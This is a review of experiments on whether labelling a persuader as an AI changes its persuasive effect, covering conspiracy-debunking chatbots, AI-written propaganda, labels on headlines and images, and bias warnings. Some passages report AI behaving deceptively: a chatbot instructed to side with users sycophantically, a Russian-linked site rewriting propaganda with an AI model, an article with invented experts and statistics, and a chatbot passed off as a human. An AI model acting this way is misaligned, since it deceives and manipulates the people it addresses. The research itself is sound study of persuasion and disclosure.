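# Does knowing that a persuader is an AI change how persuasive it is?

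## The question, and what the first studies left open (to 2024)

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people believe with one short article or conversation. To measure this persuasion, researchers ask people to rate a belief or attitude before and after they read or talk, then compare the change with that of people who saw nothing relevant. This comparison doesn't show where the influence comes from. The words alone may persuade people, in which case they would be just as persuasive if a human had written them. Or the influence may depend on what people think of machines, for instance that a computer has no side to take, or that nobody should trust one on politics.

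The answer determines what disclosure can achieve, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require some AI systems to identify themselves. If people discount arguments from a machine, disclosure makes the AI less persuasive. If they consider machines more impartial than people, disclosure makes it more persuasive, which lawmakers presumably don't want. If persuasion depends almost entirely on the content, disclosure leaves it about as strong as before, though people may well still want to know that they are dealing with an AI.

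### Message, label and disclosure

Three different comparisons are easily confused here. Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre. A volunteer and a language model each write a leaflet in favour of the charge, and residents rate their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading one of them. (The numbers are invented.) When no author is named, the volunteer's leaflet raises support by 6 points and the model's by 8. This 2-point difference is the *message effect*. The researchers then give only the model's leaflet to a new group, telling half that a volunteer wrote it and half that an AI did. Support rises by 9 points in the first half and 7 in the second, so the *label effect* is minus 2. The model's leaflet raises support by 7 points with an AI label and 8 with no label, so the *disclosure effect* is minus 1.

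A disclosure law can produce only the disclosure effect, because no law labels AI-written text as human. How far the disclosure effect differs from the label effect depends on what people assume when they see no label. The two should be about equal if nearly everyone assumes that a person wrote an unlabeled leaflet. But if most readers already suspect AI, they learn little from the notice, and the disclosure effect can be near zero even when the label effect is large.

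Many experiments measure credibility rather than persuasion, by asking people how accurate or trustworthy a text seems. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, pooled 30 experiments on news and found that machine authorship slightly lowered such ratings. A reader can think less of a source and still be persuaded by it, so the lower ratings don't show that an AI byline makes a text less persuasive.

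Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11. It did not reliably change how far they thought themselves in the right or how willing they were to make amends, so the trust ratings alone would have made the warning look more successful than it was. The contrast is weaker than the title suggests, though, because the shifts in ratings were also small and the estimate for feeling in the right moved in the same direction (0.08 standard deviations lower, with a margin of error that includes zero).

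### Two experiments from 2024

The study that drew most attention to AI persuasion was *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Psychologists had long regarded conspiracy beliefs as nearly immune to evidence. A common explanation was that people hold them to meet a need for certainty, control or a sense of being special. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too generic. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who share one may hold it for quite different reasons, but a language model can respond to the reasons each person gives.

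Their experiments covered 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory in their own words and gave the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, condensed this into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis kept only people who leaned towards believing it. In the treatment group, the model received the person's reasons and rating and an instruction to talk them out of the belief. The two then exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. In the control group, people had a conversation in the same format with the same model about something harmless: the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone then rated the sentence again.

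In the first of the two main studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Relative to its starting level, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group. The second study used slightly different wording and found a gap of 12.3 points. These results are usually summarised as a fall of about 20%. Most people did not abandon their theory. In the first study, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, against 2% of the control group. Researchers were more surprised by how long the change lasted. Costello and colleagues followed up with participants from the first study after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant drift back towards the old belief.

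All the participants knew that they were talking to an AI. Costello and colleagues told them so to avoid deceiving anyone, though they noted that earlier work had mostly found people less receptive to corrections and advice labeled as coming from an AI. The control conversation accounts for any effect of simply chatting with an AI, but not for how knowing that the source is an AI changes an argument's persuasiveness. A human expert with the same facts would have done better than 20% if people discount what an AI says, or worse if they find an AI disarming.

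The data contain some hints about whether the messenger or the evidence mattered, but they don't settle much. People who trusted generative AI more changed their minds more, which suggests that the messenger mattered. But people who trusted institutions more also changed their minds more, so the pattern may reflect a general tendency to trust, and nobody assigned trust at random. Even among those with minimal trust in AI, the estimated falls in belief ranged from about 7 to 14 points. The conversations did not reduce belief among the few participants who named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. That is what one would expect if evidence matters, but these were only 1.2% of cases and the estimate is extremely imprecise.

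*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), the other early landmark, has the opposite gap. The researchers took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably linked to Iran or Russia. One claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4, wrote three new versions of each article from a sentence or two giving its main point and three unrelated propaganda pieces as examples of style. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics and stated how far they agreed with the main claims of the other four without having read about them.

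Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. The message effect was about 4 points in favour of the human propagandists. Much of that gap came from two of the 18 machine-written articles, which never made the intended point. Once a human reader had removed them, agreement rose to 45.6% and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Giving GPT-3 a better prompt, with a plain statement of the claim and better-written examples, brought agreement to 46.4%. With a better prompt and the best of the three versions on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, above the originals. That last figure is somewhat inflated, because the best versions were chosen by their results in the same survey, and some will have scored well by luck. The originals were also a weak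 benchmark, since they contained typos and grammatical errors and barely half of respondents thought them well written.

Only 38.7% of respondents found the original articles trustworthy, yet reading them nearly doubled agreement. The gap between credibility and persuasion therefore also appears with unlabeled articles written by humans.

Goldstein and colleagues did not tell readers who or what had written the articles, so their experiment measures only the message effect. They suggested the effect of labelling AI-generated text as a subject for later research. When the experiment ran in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, few readers would have wondered whether a machine had written a news article, so an unlabelled text was in practice close to one labelled as human-written. Readers today may well assume something different, which would make the same unlabelled article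 a different baseline.

### What a label might be expected to do

Psychologists had studied how people respond to advice from machines for decades before chatbots, and their work supports predictions in both directions. The best-known idea is algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust advice less because a machine gave it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done, and could stake their bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a more accurate statistical model. Those who had first seen the model make mistakes chose it less often, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They were less forgiving of an error by the model than of the same error by a person.

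The aversion followed from seeing the algorithm err, so this finding does not show that people distrust algorithms in general, as later writers often claim. Applied to persuasion, it predicts that knowing a persuader is an AI will make it less persuasive mainly to people who have noticed a chatbot being wrong. That group was small in 2021 and must be very large now.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse tendency in people who had no such experience to go on. In one of their experiments 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. Half heard that the number came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The measure was the weight people gave to the advice:

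weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way towards advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% of the way towards advice labelled as coming from a person. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would have moved to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human label. Forecasts of hit songs and romantic attraction gave similar results, although researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the attraction result expected aversion to the algorithm. The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment, and people who made forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did.

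This is a label effect in the strict sense, because the advice was identical and only its labeled source changed. But the advice was a number, which is very different from an argument. Nobody in these experiments wanted participants to believe anything in particular about the stranger's weight, so there was no hidden motive for them to suspect or resist. In persuasion, the persuader's motive is the main thing people have to worry about.

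The machine heuristic, the mental shortcut that machines are objective and have no agenda, is more directly about motive. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had 160 people book a flight through an automated agent or a human one, and found that people were more willing to give the machine their credit card details. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, this held only for people who already believed machines were superior; for the rest, the type of agent made no difference. The shortcut could matter more on political subjects. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, point out that a chatbot is neither a Democrat nor a Republican. It may therefore not arouse the suspicion that a human opponent would.

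An AI label might also help because people are less embarrassed to admit a mistake to a program than to another person. People who feel cornered tend to attack the source instead of reconsidering. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people worry less about the impression they make on a computer, and that users of counselling chatbots value being able to raise stigmatised subjects without being judged. On this non-judgment hypothesis, an AI label should help most when the belief is personal and giving it up is awkward. Both teams later tested these ideas by introducing the same chatbot as an AI or as a person, and got conflicting results.

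These accounts are compatible. The same AI label could make a chatbot less persuasive to a user who has seen it invent a fact and more persuasive to a user who hates to lose an argument. The average effect across both users might well be close to zero.

This was roughly the state of the evidence when language models arrived. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human communicators. AI was less effective at changing people's intentions, but about as effective at changing their perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. According to a summary from CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, AI influenced behaviour more than humans did when communication was one-way, but not when people could reply. The overall average is a weak guide to what happens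 when a fluent chatbot argues with someone about vaccines, because it covers systems as varied as robot journalists, virtual assistants, recommendation systems and AI doctors. It also counts perceptions as a persuasion outcome, which mixes agreeing with a source with thinking well of it.

Newer models have since become more persuasive than human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, but the advantage disappeared against coached debaters once the AI had to write at human speed and length. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found across 19 models and 76,977 people that conversations with more checkable claims persuaded more. AI-written propaganda is also in use outside the laboratory.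 *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russian-linked site posing as an American news outlet. After the site began rewriting stories with an OpenAI model in September 2023, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day, with no significant loss of persuasiveness or credibility among American readers.

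## What an AI label does to a written message (2023 to 2026)

In the first experiments on labelled AI text, people rated what they read, and the label usually lowered their ratings. *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3's messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination with those of the CDC, the main American public health agency. People thought GPT-3's messages were more effective than the CDC's when they did not know the source, but gave lower ratings to messages labelled as AI-written. In Palmer and Spirling (2024), judges who did not know the author found a language model's arguments about American politics at least as convincing as those of human crowd workers, but judges who did know preferred the human arguments.

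Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 Americans and Britons. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a label that called the headline false. The AI label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, even when people had written them. The second experiment suggested that this happened because readers took the label to mean that an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label did not lower ratings when the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft.

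People may favour humans without showing algorithm aversion. In one study, 1,203 online participants rated adverts and campaign texts by professional writers and by GPT-4. Learning who the author was raised their opinion of the professionals' texts but did not change their opinion of GPT-4's. If this pattern is general, the label effect is negative and the disclosure effect is zero.

### Labels on a policy argument

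Ratings like these led many to expect that a label would also make AI text less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each person rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read an AI-written message about it and rated it again. The four policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages would have a persuasive effect that a label could reduce. They also corrected the factual errors in the messages. The conditions differed only in whether the message was attributed to an "expert AI model", a human policy expert or nobody.

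The messages moved views by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (95% interval −2.89 to 0.80) and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (−1.73 to 1.96). Neither difference was statistically significant. Contrary to the earlier rating studies, the labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. The word "expert" may have helped the AI, and Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that a plainer or more sceptical label could have a different effect.

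In the AI-label group, 95% of people noticed the label and believed it, as did 89% in the human-label group. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. So for many readers, an AI label would only have confirmed a suspicion. If unsure readers respond halfway between those who thought the writer was human and those who thought it was an AI, the disclosure effect in this sample should be about half the label effect.

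Two findings suggest that the human label had some advantage. Older people moved 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human one (interval −5.80 to −0.46), which is about a third of the average persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues examined five traits, including age, and the age result remained narrowly significant after they corrected for testing all five. When they dropped everyone who had disbelieved the label, the gap between AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance (p = 0.063). This second result may be misleading, because the exclusion removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. If the people who suspected that the "human" text was written by AI were also harder to persuade, removing them would by itself widen the gap.

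### What a non-significant result leaves possible

These numbers fall short of proving the paper's title. A 95% interval covers the true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data, so its lower end is a fair guide to how much persuasion a label might be costing:

- Against the human label, the loss could be as large as 2.89 points. Since 2.89 ÷ 9.74 = 0.30, the AI label may have removed up to about 30% of the persuasion.
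- Against no label, the loss could be as large as 1.73 points, and 1.73 ÷ 9.74 = 0.18, or about 18%.

At the upper ends of the same intervals, the AI label would have *increased* persuasion by 8% and 20%. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between the AI and human labels, nearly a third of the whole effect. With the precision they achieved, they had a little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a real gap of 1.5 points.

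Researchers need an equivalence test to show that a label makes no meaningful difference. They set the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the true difference is smaller. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) did this for a labelled chatbot and ruled out effects larger than 3.7 points. The figures from Gallegos and colleagues would rule out a difference of 2 points between the AI label and no label, but not a difference of 1 point. One point is a tenth of the message's persuasive effect, which is trivial for a single reader but may matter for a campaign that reaches millions, a concern Gallegos and colleagues also raise.

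### A British news article, and warnings about AI

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample than most studies in this field, which recruit volunteers from online panels. It surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024, drawn from a random sample of postal addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page made to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a one-sentence note that ChatGPT had generated it.

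The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a 4-point scale. Support for the policy barely changed (−0.022 on a 5-point scale, p = 0.616), and the p-value implies that the label is unlikely to have lowered it by much more than 0.1 points. The study cannot establish that the label reduced credibility without reducing persuasion, because it had no group that read nothing and no measure of support beforehand to show how much the article itself persuaded readers. If the article persuaded no one, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy rests on settled political commitments that a single exposure can hardly shift. This is plausible, but if the article could not change readers' support, their responses cannot show whether a label makes it less persuasive.

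Wang and colleagues' most useful finding may be that the label lowered perceived accuracy much less in the half of the sample that first read a short explanation of generative AI (about 0.08 points) than in the other half (0.24). They had expected the explanation to make people warier. At the time, more than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, and surprise may have caused some of the drop. If so, the drop should be smaller today.

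A bare label may be too weak to matter unless people also hear why they should distrust AI. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*). ChatGPT wrote a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. The byline named either ChatGPT or a fictitious human, Alex Kennedy. Before reading the article, some people in the ChatGPT byline group read a passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and make things up. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with several claims, for example that lower taxes for high earners benefit all of society.

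The warning lowered trust in AI-generated information in both experiments but did not significantly reduce the article's influence in either (p = 0.603 and p = 0.071). Whether the byline named ChatGPT or Alex Kennedy made no significant difference, and the small differences favoured ChatGPT. The first experiment also tested the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it had no detectable effect.

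In the second experiment, a short fact-check after the article significantly reduced its influence, but this does not show that correcting the content works better than warning about the source. Each group had only about 100 people, and the test statistics imply that the warning removed roughly 11% of the article's influence in the first experiment and 30% in the second. The fact-check removed about 43%, which was not significantly more than the warning, and the two together removed about three quarters. A longer, more specific warning may well have some effect that the experiment was too small to establish.

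### Images, and posts that are true or false

Labels on images have had clearer effects. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post implied that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism, another that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York. After an unrelated, distracting task, people said how much they believed the claim. Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

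Those averages cover every label that Wittenberg and colleagues tested, including ones describing the post as manipulated, false or misleading. Labelling the image only as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment (interval −0.24 to −0.03). This would be about 3.5 points on a policy scale like the one in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, and the interval from Gallegos and colleagues excludes a drop that large compared with no label. So the difference between the label's effects on images and on arguments is probably real, although the two experiments differed in many ways besides the medium.

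In the spring of 2024, 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight short science posts. GPT-4 had written all eight, four accurate and four misleading, and a random selection carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice made the accurate posts less credible and the misleading ones more credible. The researchers propose that the label first makes readers think of machine objectivity, which helps false claims, and then of a lack of human expertise, which hurts true ones.

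A simpler possibility is that the notice only made readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had used a pilot test to pick accurate posts that people found credible (above 3.5 out of 5) and misleading posts that people mostly disbelieved (between 1.5 and 2.5), so less certainty would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle and produce this pattern. Either way, the experiment measured credibility, not persuasion. Altay and Gilardi found no such reversal with their headlines, where the label lowered ratings of true and false claims alike.

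### Evidence and reasons

A label may affect a picture more than an argument because a photograph persuades by recording something that happened. If an AI made the picture, it records nothing, and the viewer loses the only evidence it offered. But learning that an AI wrote the case for paying college athletes doesn't change how good the case is. Wittenberg and colleagues point to this difference when they warn against applying results on text to images, and Gallegos and colleagues suspect that labels had little effect on their own messages because the messages consisted of facts and reasoning.

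Comparing AI labels with "false" labels gives this some support. On headlines, the AI label had less than a third of the effect of the "false" label (2.66 points against 9.33). On images, it had about 60% of the effect (0.14 standard deviations against 0.23), a gap that was not statistically significant. People seem to treat "AI made this picture" as close to "this did not happen", but "AI wrote this headline" as a much weaker reason for doubt. The comparison is rough, because the headline figures combine ratings of accuracy with willingness to share. Every image in the study was misleading, so it can't show how a label affects an AI-made picture that illustrates something true.

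If the explanation is right, labels should also matter for text that readers have to take on trust. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, tested the claim that flu vaccination is safe in pregnancy, which few people can check for themselves. Their 543 Chinese participants believed it more when the correction came from the national health authority than when it came from the chatbot DeepSeek, by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale. But the DeepSeek label did not significantly reduce belief compared with an unnamed source (p = 0.706). This fits the favouritism pattern, since naming the authority increased belief and naming the AI reduced it little or not at all. The researchers did not measure prior beliefs, so these are differences in final belief.

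The second experiment by Spearing and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Its article relied on invented experts, statistics and quotations, including a made-up professor whose research supposedly showed a 30% rise in innovation after tax incentives for technology startups. Readers have reason to believe such claims only if they trust whoever reports them. Yet the article was at least as influential under ChatGPT's name as under a human one, and the warning, which said that AI tools fabricate this kind of evidence, had no significant effect on its influence. Readers may not think of a statistic in an article as depending on the author's word, even when it does.

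Emotional text can also stay persuasive when labelled as AI-made. In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025) gave 480 American smokers frightening or humorous messages by ChatGPT about blindness, hip fractures and other lesser-known effects of smoking. Those who thought that experts and creative writers had made the campaign found its source more credible than those who thought an AI had (5.85 against 5.49 out of 7), but they did not see smoking as any riskier. The frightening messages raised perceived risk compared with an unrelated text, so there was an effect that the AI label could have reduced. The messages did not significantly change intentions to quit under either label, so there was no clear effect on intentions for the label to reduce.

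Most of these experiments avoided subjects on which people already take sides. A label may work differently on those subjects, because readers also judge the author's motives. *Receptive to AI* (2025) found, across four studies with 2,116 people, that when a message argued against people's own views on a potentially polarising issue, they thought an AI source was less biased than a human one and less intent on persuading them. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose topics that do not divide people, so they could hardly have detected such an advantage.

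## The same chatbot introduced as an AI or as a person (2025 and 2026)

The source could matter more in a conversation than in a byline, because people have to answer it, defend a belief to it and perhaps admit that they were wrong. Three experiments tested this by giving people the same chatbot and varying whether it was introduced as an AI or a person. In all three, the chatbot used facts to argue against a doubtful belief that the participant already held, a format known as a debunking dialogue.

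### An AI or an "expert"

Boissin and colleagues studied 955 people: 506 described a conspiracy theory they believed, and the other 449, who had none to report, described some other belief that most experts reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels (p above 0.25). Having the chatbot write more like a person made no significant difference either.

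This null result has some weaknesses. The word "expert" only implied that the partner was human. In their final comments, 45% of the expert group clearly took their partner for a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If only that 45% responded to the label, a real 6-point advantage for a human would appear as less than 3 points across the group. Boissin and colleagues still found no significant difference when they excluded people who had suspected an AI. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

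The experiment could have missed a modest effect. The margin of error for the difference between the two types of belief is about 2.4 points, and the margin for the label should be similar because both comparisons split the same people roughly in half. If so, a p-value above 0.25 means the estimated label effect is smaller than about 1.4 points in either direction. In the worst case, the true effect could be nearly 4 points, about half the average fall in belief.

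Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favours the model without the label by about 518,000 to 1 over a model with six extra terms, which were the label, the writing style, and every combination of label, style and type of belief. That ratio reflects all six terms together, so it isn't the odds against a label effect. If each term contributed equally, the label alone would account for a ratio of about 9 to 1.

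### Expertise and being human

In the preprint *Artificial Influence?* (2025), Goel and colleagues studied 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Participants talked for up to five rounds with ChatGPT-4o, which the researchers introduced as ChatGPT, as an expert on the topic, or as a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. People became less certain of their belief under all three labels, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. The expert label worked significantly better than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label did not.

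That doesn't establish that the expert label was more persuasive than the ChatGPT label. Two labels can have similar effects even if only one differs significantly from a third. Neither the preprint's summary nor Goel's (2025) article about the study, *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, directly compares the expert and ChatGPT labels.

Even a clear advantage for the expert could come from being an expert or from being human. The expert and the fellow respondent are both human, so the gap between them is evidence that expertise helps. The fairest test of humanness here compares the fellow respondent with ChatGPT. The difference was not significant, although people may assume ChatGPT knows more than a stranger in a survey. Gallegos and colleagues matched expertise more closely by calling both sources experts, and also found no significant difference.

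The result also gives little support to the non-judgment hypothesis. Conceding to a fellow respondent who openly disagrees should be awkward, yet the chatbot was not significantly more persuasive when it was introduced as ChatGPT. The ChatGPT label was also no more effective among people who considered AI objective or knowledgeable.

### A human advantage on COVID-19

Ballot and colleagues expected an AI label to help most when a belief is personal, so they chose conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They recruited Americans and Britons with negative attitudes to the vaccine and analysed data from 554 of them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued against each person's theory for three rounds. One group knew they were talking to an AI, and another believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A control group chatted with the model about the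 fire department.

To make the human label believable, the researchers invented backstories, delayed the chatbot's replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. A second copy of the model rewrote the arguments in a more human tone for both groups, so that the style would not differ with the label.

Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points under the human label and 7 under the AI label. The 5.9-point gap (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2) was in the opposite direction to the prediction. The three human identities worked about equally well, and none was a medical expert, so expertise is unlikely to explain the gap. Under the human label, more people moved from belief to doubt, meaning below the midpoint of the scale (18% against 12%), but that difference was not significant.

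The main weakness is that Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a human, and recruited others to reach the planned sample. People who suspect a cover story may also be harder to persuade, and the AI-label group kept its share of such people. Those removed were similar to those kept in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers did not measure how suspicious or persuadable participants were. They acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible participants.

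A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this could matter. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that 182 people remained in the human-label group. With the 87 put back, there would be 269:

average fall = (182 × 12.9 + 87 × average fall among those removed) ÷ 269

- If the people removed had changed as much as the AI-label group (7.1 points), the average would be 11.0 and the gap would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4.
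- If they had not changed at all, the average would be 8.8 and the gap about 1.7.

A gap of 4 points would probably still be statistically significant, but one of 1.7 would not. The gap would disappear entirely only if the 87 had become about 5 points *more* confident in their theories. So the exclusions probably inflated the human advantage but are unlikely to have created all of it.

The 87 also show how hard it is to pass a chatbot off as a person. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94% of those who had talked to a language model correctly identified it as an AI. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), about three quarters did so after a debate. All three label experiments gave every group information about the source, so they measure the label effect and not the disclosure effect.

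People's guesses about the source are weaker evidence than randomly assigned labels. In the debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved more towards its position. In the 2026 study, people who thought the model was human were persuaded more often, but there were only nine of them and the difference was not significant. The conversation may also influence the guess, since someone who has just lost an argument may decide that their opponent knew too much to be human.

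### Does the AI seem neutral?

Participants in Ballot and colleagues' study rated the AI 0.68 points less neutral than the supposed human on a 7-point scale, and found it more threatening to their freedom and self-image. Both the machine heuristic and the non-judgment hypothesis predict the reverse. In a statistical model of the results, the neutrality ratings accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, so being convinced may have made them think better of their partner. The exclusions could have affected the ratings too, because someone who suspects a trick is unlikely to rate their partner as neutral.

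DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, avoided the timing problem by changing people's view of the chatbot before the conversation. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Over three rounds, ChatGPT then argued for the view most academic economists hold.

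Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Democrats read about his million-dollar donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his donations to Joe Biden's campaign. The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%) and the lighter one by 23%. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that AI systems may be biased. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning.

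The transcripts suggest that the warning worked by prompting people to argue back. Those who had read the stronger version wrote more and argued more, and they showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or losing attention. This is what one would expect from persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them. Still, the chatbot kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect after a warning that directly attacked its neutrality. The experiment had no human persuader, so it shows that seeming biased makes an AI less persuasive, but not that an AI normally seems less biased than a person.

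*Receptive to AI*, by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, made that comparison with written messages that opposed the reader's view. Readers rated the AI as less biased than even a supposed expert on universal healthcare (4.21 against 5.06) and as less intent on persuading them (5.26 against 6.54). Readers were also more receptive to a message about vaccination from Google's Bard than from a social media influencer, and to one about gun control from an AI than from an advocacy group.

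People have reason to suspect influencers and advocacy groups, so these last two comparisons favour the AI. Receptiveness also differs from persuasion, since a person can be more willing to hear the other side and remain just as opposed to it. The published version, *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views*, describes its evidence of attitude change as "preliminary".

If debunking worked because people considered the chatbot impartial, telling them it had an agenda should make the debunking less effective. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested this as part of an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the dialogue. The chatbot still reduced conspiracy beliefs when people knew it aimed to change their minds, and when the researchers asked them to debate it. It failed only when it was instructed to persuade without counterevidence. Costello told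 Nautilus that the adversarial versions were a response to the popular idea that people open up to a neutral robot. But each version had only about 160 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss of a quarter of the effect.

A similar warning does seem to reduce AI persuasion on political attitudes. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this reduced attitude change by an estimated 48%, though the percentage depends on how one averages across topics. The warning reduced attitude change by 2.1 points, compared with an average change of 8.4 points without it, which is a reduction of about a quarter.

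Motive may matter more in politics because a persuader can mislead people about housing policy just by leaving out the other side's best arguments. A conspiracy theory, by contrast, often depends on a claim that can be undermined with one fact. David Rand, a co-author of both studies, gave The Wall Street Journal the example of the claim that jet fuel could not have melted the steel in the Twin Towers. Steel loses about half its strength well before it melts, which is a good answer to that claim whatever the chatbot's motive.

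### Why Boissin and Ballot disagree

The two results conflict less than they first appear to. Boissin and colleagues kept suspicious participants in their main analysis, so their result is more fairly compared with the adjusted gap of about 4 points from Ballot and colleagues. The margin of error is about 3 points for that gap and about 2.4 for Boissin's estimate. An advantage of 2 or 3 points for the human label would be compatible with both, so some of the disagreement may be chance.

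The cover stories probably explain part of the rest. An unnamed "expert" only weakly suggests a human, while a trainee with a backstory gives people a specific person to imagine and a harmless reason for the conversation. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the story itself, since people might respond more warmly to a student practising difficult conversations than to a human official.

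Ballot and colleagues put more weight on the topic. They argue that people are warier of AI on health, where mistakes are serious, and look harder at the source when a subject matters to them. They acknowledge that standard theories of persuasion instead predict that people who care about a subject will pay more attention to the arguments and less to who is making them. Goel reports that the conversations did not reduce false beliefs about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, with or without the AI label, which is some evidence that the subject is difficult for a chatbot.

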